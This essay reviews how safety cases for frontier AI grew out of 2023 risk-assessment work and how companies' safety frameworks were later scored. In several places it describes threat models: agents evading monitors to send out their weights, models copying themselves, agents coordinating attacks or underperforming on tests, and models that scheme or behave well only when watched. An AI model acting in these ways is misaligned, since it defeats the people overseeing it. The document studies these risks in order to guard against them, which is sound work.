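These formats are mainly descriptive. In a risk register, the entry for theft of a model might read "likelihood low; safeguards: encryption, access controls; owner: head of security". In a safety case, the company would have to explain why the likelihood is low. It might argue that a thief needs two employees' credentials, that outside testers failed to get them in three months, and that those testers were about as skilled as the thieves it worries about. A reviewer could then challenge the claim about the testers' skill, which is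 probably the weakest step, whereas the register entry gives no reasoning to challenge.

The bow tie diagram, one of the techniques that Koessler and Schuett recommended, spread through the oil industry in the years after the Piper Alpha fire, when offshore operators had to start writing safety cases.

Koessler and Schuett also warn that carrying out a risk assessment may be easier and cheaper than acting on it. They say it is essential that companies set up structures to ensure the results affect their decisions, but they don't describe any. A safety case can be such a structure if somebody has the power to reject it.

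### Khlaaf's recommendation

Four months before the review, Khlaaf (2023) wrote in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI needs safety cases. Khlaaf, who wrote the paper at Trail of Bits, a security consultancy in New York, wanted AI researchers to stop borrowing words and methods from safety engineering without the reasoning behind them.

One of Khlaaf's complaints is that researchers treat alignment as if it were safety. To an engineer, alignment with human intentions is a requirement, a statement of what the system should do. Safety is about the harm a system causes, and a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its makers intended. A self-driving car that gets its passenger to work as fast as possible may meet the requirement and still endanger cyclists.

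Khlaaf also objects to using hardware methods, such as fault trees and failure modes analysis, on AI. Valves wear out at random, so an engineer can test a thousand of them and calculate a failure rate. Software doesn't wear out, but its design can contain errors that cause failures until somebody fixes them. For example, two parts of a program may change the same number at the same moment and produce a wrong result. Engineers call such failures systematic, and Khlaaf argues that failure rates don't help find them.

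This goes a little too far, because a systematic fault can still have a rate. Suppose a filter misses every dangerous request in one language. If 1% of dangerous requests are in that language, the filter misses 1% of all dangerous requests, and a company can measure that rate. But the figure holds only as long as people keep making the same kinds of requests. Once attackers discover the gap, they will all use that language and the filter will miss everything. So Khlaaf is right about the cases that matter most for misuse.

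For ordinary software, engineers rely on rigorous development and testing instead of failure rates. Khlaaf writes that other techniques, such as STPA or safety cases, are "additionally necessary" to analyse what emerges when the parts of a system interact. Khlaaf doesn't discuss safety cases by name anywhere else in the paper, but refers readers to a 2010 overview by two engineers at Adelard, a British safety consultancy where Khlaaf used to work.

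However, much of the paper is about describing where and how people will use a system, which every safety case needs to do. Makers of self-driving cars call this the operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city in the snow. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular design of aircraft rather than flying machines in general. Khlaaf wants AI developers to assess a model separately for each intended use.

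Assessors look for the hazards in one use of a system by going through lists of the people involved, the parts of the system, the characteristics that the law protects from discrimination, and the things of value that could be harmed. For example, a program that looks for skin cancer may miss cancers in patients who aren't white if its training images show mostly white skin. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B on the scale that OpenAI had used for Codex.

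The number of combinations grows quickly. The basic lists have eight kinds of people, six parts of the system, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which makes

$$8 \times 6 \times 19 \times 7 = 6{,}384$$

combinations for one use. Khlaaf lists 17 fields in which people might use AI, so a general-purpose model would have more than 100,000. Assessors could skip most of them at a glance, but the number does show why Khlaaf considers it intractable to assess a general-purpose model for everything at once.

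A safety case that assumes a specific use suits a hospital buying a diagnostic program much better than it suits an AGI company. A company could write a convincing safety case for a model that answers tax questions, assuming customers use it only for that. But thieves who steal the model can use it for anything, and the intended use is also irrelevant if the model escapes human control. For catastrophic risks, the hardest part of the company's argument is showing that the model will stay within its limits.

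In 2023 the NTIA, a US government agency, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable, and whether accountability practices could have any effect without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. Trail of Bits replied in its *ToB NTIA Comments* that such practices could only help to check claims that developers had already specified, and to provide "argumentation" about the system's evaluation and risk assessment. A safety case consists mostly of these two elements, a specified claim and an argument that supports it.

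### Why safety cases may be missing

Koessler and Schuett don't say why they left out safety cases, so any explanation is partly guesswork. They had probably come across the term, since Khlaaf's paper, which they cite on risk matrices, the weaknesses of hardware methods and the advantages of STPA, recommends STPA and safety cases in the same sentence. They adopted STPA, even though it was missing from the standard they started with, but not safety cases.

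The most likely explanation for the omission is how Koessler and Schuett searched. They were looking for techniques that help a company identify, analyse or evaluate risks, and a safety case is an argument that uses the results of those techniques. If this explanation is right, safety cases were left out because they fell outside the search, not because Koessler and Schuett considered and rejected them.

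But the lists can't prove this, because only about half of the more than 100 techniques the search found appear among the ten chosen or in the appendix of other "popular" ones. Safety cases may have been among the rest. They would have passed the review's main tests, since a safety case can address harm to society and rare events.

Koessler and Schuett may also have thought of safety cases as a kind of documentation, which they explicitly left for later. This is the only explanation with some direct support in the review. Such a view would be slightly unfair, because writing the argument often reveals missing evidence. Buhl and colleagues later gave this as a reason for companies to write safety cases.

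The review may also have left out safety cases because it took the company's risk tolerance for granted. Koessler and Schuett could describe how to draw a risk matrix without deciding which levels of risk were unacceptable, but anyone writing a safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough.

The British origin of safety cases is a weak explanation for their absence from the review. American nuclear and aviation regulators rely more on specific rules and probability targets, so a researcher who reads mainly American guidelines could easily miss safety cases. But GovAI was based in Oxford, and Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as common in nuclear power and aviation, two of the four industries that the review covered. The term had also spread beyond Britain by 2012, when the International Atomic Energy Agency published a guide to safety cases for the disposal of radioactive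 waste.

The survey's omission of safety cases probably has a simpler explanation. GovAI drew its statements from AI companies and its own field, where safety cases were not yet a common topic. The respondents who added 50 more practices came from much the same circles. An engineer from a British nuclear plant might have suggested safety cases first.

### The first scaling policies

In September 2023 AI companies began to publish policies for dealing with dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on 19 September, covers catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened otherwise. Anthropic gives thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of the scale, a much lower threshold than the review's.

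A week later the research organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, explained the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wrote that such a policy specifies the level of capabilities a company can handle safely with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue. It thought good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe if most companies adopted them, but it did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

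These policies mostly work like statement 16 in the survey. The company tests its models for certain dangerous capabilities and carries on as long as it doesn't find them. Once a model gets too close to the limit, the company must improve its protections, and stop if it can't.

Anthropic's policy at least hinted at something stricter. It sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and ASL-4 was for more dangerous models that did not exist yet. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano, who had founded the organisation that METR was then part of, approved of the policy's preliminary guidance on ASL-4, which included "an affirmative case for safety that will require novel science".

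To make an affirmative case, a company has to give positive reasons to believe that the model is safe, as in a safety case. Under the tests for lower levels, it can go ahead because it has found no sign of danger. But Anthropic had not yet worked out the requirements for ASL-4. When it announced the policy, it said that these might include methods of assurance that were still unsolved research problems, such as examining a model's inner workings to show that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically.

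Anthropic therefore postponed the strictest requirement to the level where it would be hardest to meet. This makes some sense, because a weak model needs less justification. But the company also gave up the chance to practise by writing a short safety case for a model plainly too weak to cause a catastrophe, and to find out where the argument was difficult before much depended on it.

### Campos's criticism

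Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, criticized the new policies on 25 October 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Campos had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, and had commented on a draft of Koessler and Schuett's review. The post recommends three starting points for companies: that review, an international standard on AI risk management, and guidelines based on the NIST framework.

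Campos never uses the term "safety case" but asks for much the same thing. To Campos, the goal of risk management is to prove that risks are below an acceptable level, and a company that can't do this has failed, even if nobody can point to a specific danger. A nuclear plant's owners can show that the chance of a large-scale catastrophe is less than one in 100,000, because engineers understand how the plant works and how it can fail, but nobody could do the same for the next GPT model.

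Campos compares the scaling policies with ISO 31000 line by line, and one of the main complaints is that the policies don't explain why a system that passes the tests is safe. For example, METR had suggested a limit for biological weapons that a model would cross if it could help most people with a life sciences degree do about as well at developing such a weapon as specialists with doctorates could without AI. Campos asks why it should be most of them, and whether it would be fine if the model helped only 10%. These questions can't be answered without a limit on the risk itself.

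The same problem affects the reasons that Anthropic did give. It wrote that an ASL-3 model would not be a threat through copying itself, because it was unlikely to get past even simple security measures and also unlikely to survive in the real world afterwards. Campos points out that "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in 1,000. The model would have to succeed at both, so if the two are independent, the chance is somewhere between

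$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-2} \quad \text{and} \quad 0.001 \times 0.001 = 10^{-6}$$

or between one in 100 and one in a million. And they probably aren't independent, because a model clever enough to steal itself would also be better than most at surviving. If each has a one in ten chance but every model that can do the first can also do the second, the chance is still one in ten.

The policies did contain some argument. Anthropic made a claim and gave two reasons for it, which is a small safety case. The argument lacked evidence for each reason, a number to compare with a limit, and someone with the authority to reject it.

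Campos also objects to what the post calls the "white knight clause" in METR's proposal, which let a company go ahead with a dangerous system if it feared that less careful rivals would otherwise build one first. Anthropic adopted only a weakened version. Campos thinks the clause cancels the commitments, since every company believes it is one of the good ones. The clause is also incompatible with a safety case, which requires a company to show that its system is safe enough, not just safer than a rival's.

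Campos's own estimates are less convincing. Campos reports that the forecasters and AI safety researchers he asked put the chance of human extinction from an ASL-3 system at several percent a year, some as high as 5%. These were informal answers from an unstated number of acquaintances, and Campos knew that this wasn't good enough. He proposes that an independent body choose forecasters, risk managers and AI experts with a range of views to estimate more specific things, such as the chance that Russia or China steals the model, and the chance that it then leaks. Companies would publish the method and, where safe, the results.

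One reader replied that hardly anyone held the position the post attacked. The reader agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but thought that writing them into law would make better rules easier to pass later. Campos doubted there would be time for this, and expected companies to lobby for the weak version by arguing that pausing was unrealistic. The two disagreed about politics and how fast AI would advance, but hardly at all about whether companies could show that their models were safe.

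## How the safety case proposals of 2024 drew on the 2023 reviews

Less than five months after Campos's post, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) published *Safety Cases*, an attempt to work out what a demonstration of safety could look like. The paper describes how a company could argue that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, defined as something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

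Clymer and colleagues cite both GovAI papers in their introduction as calls for developers to provide evidence that their systems are safe, and complain that the details of this evidence "have not been spelled out". That is fair to the survey, whose statements were deliberately abstract, but less fair to the review, in which Koessler and Schuett explained ten techniques step by step. Koessler and Schuett didn't explain how a company should combine the results into a reason for releasing a model, though, and Clymer and colleagues set out to do so.

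### Six steps

Suppose a company wants to give customers access to an AI agent that writes software. The framework would take it through these steps:

| Step | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes the whole system and the decision | The agents, their monitors and the staff who check alerts; 1,000 customers for six months |
| 2 | Lists the outcomes it must prevent | An agent's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leave the company's servers |
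| 3 | Justifies its assumptions about the setting | Thieves can't steal the weights without help from the AI |
| 4 | Divides the system into small subsystems | One agent and its monitor |
| 5 | Assesses what each subsystem could do alone | An agent gets past its monitor and sends out its weights |
| 6 | Assesses what subsystems could do together | Hundreds of agents try at the same moment |

Clymer and colleagues modelled these steps on traditional methods such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the review had rejected as possibly too simple for AI. Steps 4 and 5 are the most like FMEA, because the company breaks the system into parts and looks for ways each could do harm. Step 2 is more like STPA, since it starts from the outcomes to prevent. Step 6 covers interactions, which the reviewers thought traditional hardware methods handled badly. The framework therefore addresses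 part of the review's objection to FMEA, but apparently by accident, since Clymer and colleagues cite a textbook on aircraft safety for the method.

Step 5 takes some arithmetic, because a company that catches one agent misbehaving will presumably do something about the others. Suppose it switches them all off the first time it catches a serious attempt to cause a catastrophe. Each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, fails because the company catches it with probability $c$, or fails unnoticed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the company catches any is

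$$\frac{s}{s + c}$$

With $s = 0.001$ and $c = 0.2$, that is about 0.5%. If there is a 10% chance that any agent makes a serious attempt, the total risk is 0.05%, half the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable limit. But an agent that fails unnoticed may learn how the monitoring works. If this raises $s$ to 0.01, the total risk is 0.48%, nearly five times the limit. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest letting the AI practise a few times before measuring its chance of success.

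Step 6 is harder to test. Agents might all attack at once and overwhelm the staff, or pool their knowledge to design a weapon that none of them could design alone. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its rules, might spread from one agent to the next. A company could watch for suspicious messages between agents, or measure whether 1,000 of them do better weapons research than ten. Neither test would be conclusive, because agents that can coordinate an attack could also coordinate to do badly on the test.

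### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues explain the arguments a company could use by comparing the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby (inability), is in jail (control) or simply doesn't steal (trustworthiness). If none of these holds, a reliable head of security might vouch that the diamond is safe (deference).

For an inability argument, a red team thinks of ways in which the AI could cause a catastrophe, and designs harmless tasks that the AI would have to be able to do first. For biological weapons, the tasks might be basic questions about how to develop them. The team then trains the AI on examples of people doing the tasks, in case it has abilities that it isn't showing. If it still fails, it probably can't cause the catastrophe either. But attackers may think of a strategy that the red team missed, or give the AI better tools.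 So the company also needs a margin of safety, such as evidence that the AI also fails much easier versions of the tasks.

A control argument works in the same way, except that the red team leaves the safeguards on and tries to get past them. The tests show whether a model could cause harm despite the monitoring if it tried.

To make a trustworthiness argument, the company has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in ordinary use. Tests can miss rare failures. If a model does something terrible once in a million conversations, a test of 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing it, while a service with ten million conversations a day will see about ten cases daily. The model may also behave well only because it expects somebody to be checking. Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling this out for advanced AI would probably require fundamental research advances.

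Deference means accepting the judgment of AI advisers that are at least as good as human experts at assessing whether another AI is safe. Before relying on them, the company still has to show that the advisers are trustworthy.

Clymer and colleagues expected companies to rely on the four kinds of argument in this order as AI became more capable. They rated 16 specific arguments on how practical they are, how strong they could be and how well they would work for very powerful AI, and none got full marks on all three.

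They also borrowed several tools from other industries. They used a five-by-five risk matrix from the International Civil Aviation Organization to show that worse outcomes need lower probability limits, and they suggested Bayesian networks as an optional way to combine the probabilities of the claims in a safety case. The review had strongly recommended risk matrices but had not recommended Bayesian networks.

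"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" makes its most original recommendation when it proposes putting AI "on trial". Outside experts would write a "risk case" describing how the system could fail, and the regulator would weigh it against the company's safety case. This is meant to address Leveson's complaint that a safety case often leaves out important dangers and that the reviewer may not notice they are missing.

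### Affirmative safety

Clymer and David Krueger, another of the four authors, soon returned to the subject with a different group that included Campos. Their paper, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer et al., 2024), proposed that regulators choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and that developers be required to show they stay below the limits.

The evidence would cover what the model does, how it works inside and how the company trained it. For example, auditors might give the company 100 models that behave identically in a set of tests, some of them secretly trained to disobey when nobody is paying attention. The company would have to pick out the deceptive ones by examining the models' internal workings. If the company's tools can't detect deception that the auditors know is there, there is little reason to trust those tools on the company's own model.

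Wasil and colleagues also wanted evidence about the company itself, including its information security, emergency plans and safety culture. Nuclear inspectors already assess safety culture by observing and interviewing staff and examining past decisions.

Their example limits are less careful. The chance of AI-enabled biological weapons causing a major security risk must stay below one in 100,000, and so must the chance of a widespread loss of control, which could include human extinction. An unprecedented concentration of power gets a limit of one in 1,000. Wasil and colleagues give no period for these limits, so a developer wouldn't know whether they apply to a year, a model or the company's existence. If the eight categories in the list were independent, a developer exactly at every limit would have a 0.22% chance of causing at least one of the disasters, mostly because of the lenient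 limits on concentration of power and economic shocks.

### The British government's safety case sketches

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, also began working on safety cases in 2024. It planned to sketch them for models more advanced than any that existed, focusing on loss of control. AISI thought that capability tests were enough to rule out the most severe risks from existing models, but that later models might need other arguments. It wanted researchers to find the gaps before those models arrived. Its partners included two leading AI companies, the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and GovAI.

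A sketch is a safety case that includes guesses. For example, it might assume that a future experiment will succeed, and set out what else the argument would need. AISI preferred detailed guesses to a vague outline because other researchers can find the flaws in them.

AISI also stressed that how reassuring it is to find no problems depends on how good the searchers are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has a serious weakness. If a red team would find such a weakness 80% of the time, and finds nothing, the chance that there is one falls to 17%. If the team would find it only 30% of the time, the chance is still 41%. In a safety case, arguing that the red team was good enough is therefore more important than reporting what it found.

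### GovAI's own proposal

"Safety Cases for Frontier AI", a GovAI paper from October 2024, has five authors, including Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, who wrote the 2023 review. The paper sketches a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account could use. The case rests on an inability argument, taken from Clymer and colleagues. Experts would decide which dangerous capabilities count as red lines, and the company would show that the model doesn't cross any of them. The company would allow for a year of improvements in prompting and in the tools people connect to the model, and would then have to write a new safety case.

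Two kinds of technique from the review reappear in the evidence for this case. The evidence includes a report on how the company identified risks, with its risk taxonomy, and the results of an expert consultation on where to draw the red lines, with the experts' names and the consultation method. The consultation could be a Delphi study, although Buhl and colleagues don't specify one. The remaining evidence comes from capability tests, outside red teams and forecasts of how much the model might improve after release, none of which the review covered.

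The objective in the sketch is that the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths stays below $10^{-7}$, or one in ten million, per year. This is much stricter than the examples in the other proposals:

| Proposal | Event | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | A catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths | 1 in 1,000 over the deployment |
| Wasil and colleagues | Widespread loss of control, possibly with human extinction | 1 in 100,000, with no period given |
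| Buhl and colleagues | At least 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10 million per year |

For a one-year deployment, the first and last limits differ by a factor of 10,000, although they cover similar events. The Dutch formula for industrial accidents would be even stricter, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance per year of 1,000 deaths. All three limits for AI are only illustrations, but their spread shows how little guidance a company had on the question the 2023 review left open.

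No track record could show that a system meets the strictest of them. If a system runs for $n$ years without such an event, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the yearly rate is below about $3/n$, so the company would need a clean record of 30 million years. It has to rely on the argument instead. Suppose the company is 99% sure that the experts chose the right red lines, 99% sure that its tests would have caught a model that crosses one, and 99% sure that no later improvement will push the model over. If these are independent, there is a 3% chance that at least one is wrong. To stay within the limit, the yearly chance of disaster in that event could be at most

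$$\frac{10^{-7}}{0.03} \approx 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

or three in a million. Nothing in the sketch comes close to showing this. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their sketch would be good enough, and they expected the first real safety cases to have vaguer objectives or to use capability thresholds in place of risk.

Their explanation of how a safety case relates to a company's safety framework (its policy for all its frontier models) is more useful. The company could argue that a model is below every capability threshold in the framework, but it would also have to justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough. Campos had looked for that explanation in the first scaling policies and had not found it.

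Buhl and colleagues also consider whether regulators should demand safety cases or write specific rules. Rules are easier to enforce and easier for outsiders to check, but they go out of date, and a regulator may not know enough to write good ones. Safety cases require the companies, which know more, to find the methods, but reviewing a safety case takes time and judgement. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for frontier AI, with rules gradually replacing them for each level of capability as people learn what works. They warn that nobody should rely on a safety case until the methods are more robust and the reviewers competent.

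### How much came from the 2023 papers?

The simplest test of influence is who cited what and who wrote what:

| Proposal | Cites the survey | Cites the review | Shares authors with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wasil and colleagues | No | No | No |
| AISI | No | No | No named authors |
| Buhl and colleagues | No | Once | Yes, with both |

The 2024 proposals drew less on the 2023 papers than their citations suggest. Clymer and colleagues cite the GovAI papers to show that people want evidence of safety, not as a source of methods. Buhl and colleagues cite the review to support the point that many known risk assessment techniques are difficult to apply to AI because it is opaque and has many uses. They don't cite the survey, which Schuett led, though they cite at least nine other works that he wrote or co-wrote.

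Reused content is also weak evidence that a safety case drew on the review, because taxonomies and expert panels are common in many industries. The clearest link is the 2024 paper on risk thresholds by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, which Buhl and colleagues draw on for how to set a safety case's objectives. Without the review, Koessler and Schuett might not have come to safety cases by this route, or so soon.

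Another possible link is Campos, who commented on drafts of the review and of the paper by Clymer and colleagues, and then co-wrote *Affirmative safety*. But Campos could have picked up the same ideas from nuclear safety.

The idea of a safety case itself more likely came from a mentoring project than from the GovAI papers. In *New report*, a forum post announcing the March paper, Clymer (2024) wrote that the idea came from seeing that Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, was offering a project called "Safety Cases for AI" in a mentoring programme for safety researchers. Much of the paper's content also comes from alignment research, including work on controlling AI systems that may be trying to cause harm. Of the 76 works that Clymer and colleagues cite, about 14 are on safety or regulation in other industries, two are the GovAI papers, and most of the rest are about AI.

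The form of the safety case came from British safety engineering. AISI and Buhl et al. both take their definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard. Clymer et al. cite a study of safety cases in six British industries and draw their example in goal structuring notation, a kind of flow chart that British engineers use to connect claims to evidence.

Engineers had also been writing safety cases for machine learning for years. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe earlier work on software that recognises pedestrians and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. Their group at the University of York had published guidance on the subject in 2021. Buhl and colleagues cite a paper on safety case templates for autonomous systems that Khlaaf co-wrote the same year. This earlier work influenced the 2024 proposals less than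 one might expect, perhaps because it was about systems with one job, but it shows that people had connected safety cases with AI before the GovAI papers.

Other readers soon treated the two lines of work as one. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which governments commissioned from a large group of experts, cites both the review and the March paper. The 2023 papers probably did more to make risk assessment a normal subject in AI governance, and to lead two people in that field to safety cases, than to supply the idea of safety cases or the methods for making them.

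### Did AI researchers misread safety cases?

Habli and colleagues, the York engineers whose method AI researchers had adapted, call the new work significant and essential, but object that it examines a model's capabilities in isolation from where people will use it. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to help with diagnoses needs to know whether that use is safe, and a finding that the model can't build a weapon is little help. Habli and colleagues propose a single argument that covers ethics, the whole system around the AI and the model itself, with the frontier safety case as one part. This approach makes sense for hospitals but, like Khlaaf's use-by-use assessments, does little about the risk of a stolen model.

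Feakins and colleagues went further in March 2026, though Habli is one of the three, so the two criticisms aren't independent. Their main complaint is that AI researchers treat a safety case as something to write when a model is ready for release. Engineers base their confidence in an aircraft on the decisions they made throughout its design, as well as on test flights. Similarly, a company that starts its safety case before training a model can remove dangerous material about biological weapons from the data. If it waits until after training, the model has already learned that material and the company can only add safeguards.

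This is a fair criticism of Clymer and colleagues, who say they focus on deployment. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who want the company to sketch the safety case while planning the training run, use it to choose safeguards, and check after release whether those safeguards work as well as predicted. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss this, but find the discussion brief.

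They also object to risk cases. The idea comes from an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which found serious faults in the aircraft's safety case and proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the proposal. But Clymer and colleagues want both documents, written by different people, so the ministry's decision doesn't settle whether their version would work. Paying somebody to argue the other side seems sensible when a company is under pressure to release a model.

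AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in dangerous industries. The most serious criticism, made by Feakins and colleagues, is that this justification no longer applies if the researchers leave out most of what those industries do. Some AI safety researchers had already criticized the analogy because engineers in most industries don't face an opponent, whereas an AI company has to worry about criminals and perhaps about the AI itself. The best reply to both criticisms is that safety cases can be justified without the analogy. If AI could cause a catastrophe and competition gives companies a reason to cut corners, that is enough to justify making them show that the risk is low. But this reply only supports putting the burden of proof on companies, and gives no reason to expect that a structured document will meet it.

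Feakins and colleagues offer a partial example, with hazards, safeguards and evidence for each stage of a model's life. It covers training and design better than the 2024 sketches but has the same gap at the end. They cite a training method that reduced scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1% in tests, and suggest that a developer might accept the scheming that remains. If that rate held in ordinary use, an AI doing a million tasks a day could still scheme in thousands of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the AI could do in each task and on a risk limit, which nobody has set.

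Another critic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thinks companies should concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing a safety case encourages people to look for reasons why a model is safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is good practice, but the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with decades of experience and still went wrong in much the way Greenblatt fears.

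An engineer with ten years in oil and gas asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why AI researchers had picked safety cases when the standard behind the 2023 review lists some 30 other methods. The engineer had never come across safety cases at work, which suggests a career outside British waters, where offshore installations must have them. The engineer guessed that somebody had suggested safety cases because they are just text and easy to understand, and that everyone else had gone along.

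One reply was that hardly any of the listed techniques do the same job as a safety case. Brainstorming, for instance, can help find risks but can't replace an argument that a system is safe. Wehner similarly described the safety case as a "meta-framework" that can use the results of other techniques, such as a Delphi study, as evidence. This fits the most likely explanation of why the review left safety cases out.

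Wehner also suggested three reasons for their popularity: they allow many kinds of evidence, they aim to show that the overall risk is low, and they seem to require less understanding of the system than other methods. The engineer accepted the first and third but not the second, because safety engineers routinely estimate overall risk with Monte Carlo simulation, Bayesian networks and frequency-number diagrams. The engineer is right about that, and Koessler and Schuett had rejected all three techniques. Wehner conceded that AI researchers might well have overlooked other useful techniques.

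The third reason, which should worry anyone who has to review a safety case, is that a company can write a fluent argument that its model is safe without understanding the model. If it tried to draw a fault tree of the model's inner workings, the blank spaces would make its ignorance obvious, but with a written argument the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

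## What AI companies adopted between 2023 and 2026

AI companies published safety frameworks while researchers worked out how to write safety cases. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most of these frameworks rely on dangerous capability evaluations, which the 2023 review deliberately left out. Companies adopted several practices that the surveyed experts had endorsed, but there is little sign in their public documents of the ten techniques that Koessler and Schuett recommended.

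### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI, the nonprofit that Campos founded, made the most detailed comparison of company frameworks with risk management in older industries. It first described what a good framework would contain in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which turns a risk tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. Each pair matches a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, with the protection required at that score, such as the share of attacks that the safeguards must stop. Under this framework, a company that can't provide the protection has to stop development until it can.

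Their example of a tolerance is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Suppose that a model with a certain hacking score would raise this chance to 40% if it had no safeguards. The safeguards then have to remove at least

$$1 - \frac{0.10}{0.40} = 75\%$$

of the risk. If the next model's score implies 80%, they have to remove 87.5%. Once a company has fixed the tolerance and knows the score, it no longer gets to choose how good its safeguards should be.

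SaferAI then graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for a practice that a company doesn't mention to 100% for an exemplary one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives these results, among others:

| Company | Risk identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
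| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic owes its first place to governance. In the two columns that make up risk assessment, OpenAI averages 30%, Meta 25% and Anthropic 23.5%.

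The bottom row shows the score a company could get by copying its peers' best practice on every criterion, which is highest for governance. SaferAI suggests this is because companies could adopt the risk committees and auditors that banks and nuclear operators already have, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. That explanation is only partly convincing, because expert panels and bow tie diagrams existed long before 2023, and Koessler and Schuett had explained how an AGI company could use them. Some of the low scores for analysis therefore also reflect companies' decisions not to adopt existing methods.

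SaferAI scored companies on what they wrote rather than what they did. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the document of test results that its framework had led people to expect. A company could also score well for having a threshold, even if the threshold was far too high. And SaferAI was not a neutral judge, because it used its own framework as the standard and had helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

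Two of the frameworks became vaguer while SaferAI was studying them. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version dropped the example and referred only to "historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places. A Californian law, SB-53, gives large developers a reason to avoid firm commitments, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when they violate their own frameworks.

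### MIRI's reading of five frameworks

In April 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a harsher assessment, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. It reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but did not score them. None of the five frameworks stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described any method for assigning probabilities.

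Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough, but it also promised a "compelling case" that it had overlooked no threat carrying substantial risk. They point out that evidence of low risk would be a good reason to leave persuasion out, but a lack of understanding is not.

Collman and colleagues also want companies to estimate the risk from threats nobody has thought of. Oil companies distinguish formally documented risks from undocumented ones, and use near misses to find more risks to document. An AI company could do that too, but its probability for the risks that remain undocumented would be mostly guesswork. Collman and colleagues accept this. They want companies to publish the guess so that others can challenge it, and they expect honest estimates to show that building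 more powerful AI is reckless.

MIRI and SaferAI found the same gap even though they want different things from AI companies. But both reviewed documents that have since changed. Collman and colleagues used OpenAI's 2023 framework and a draft of xAI's, and Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026.

### Six recommendations from the survey

The survey's statements included all the practices in the table below. The right-hand column combines SaferAI's 2025 findings with Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

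| Recommendation | What companies had committed to |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | Common. Ten of 12 frameworks had a reasonably clear procedure for deciding whether to go ahead |
| Assess risks before training | Little. Anthropic's reports cover models already in use |
| Commission third-party audits | Some. G42 promised yearly audits, Anthropic yearly reviews of procedure, OpenAI outside checks on security |
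| Have an internal audit team | Rare. Seven frameworks, including OpenAI's and Meta's, had nothing |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | Rare. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail |
| Publish risk assessments and justify the remaining risk | Anthropic in regular reports; OpenAI promised its reasoning for major deployments |

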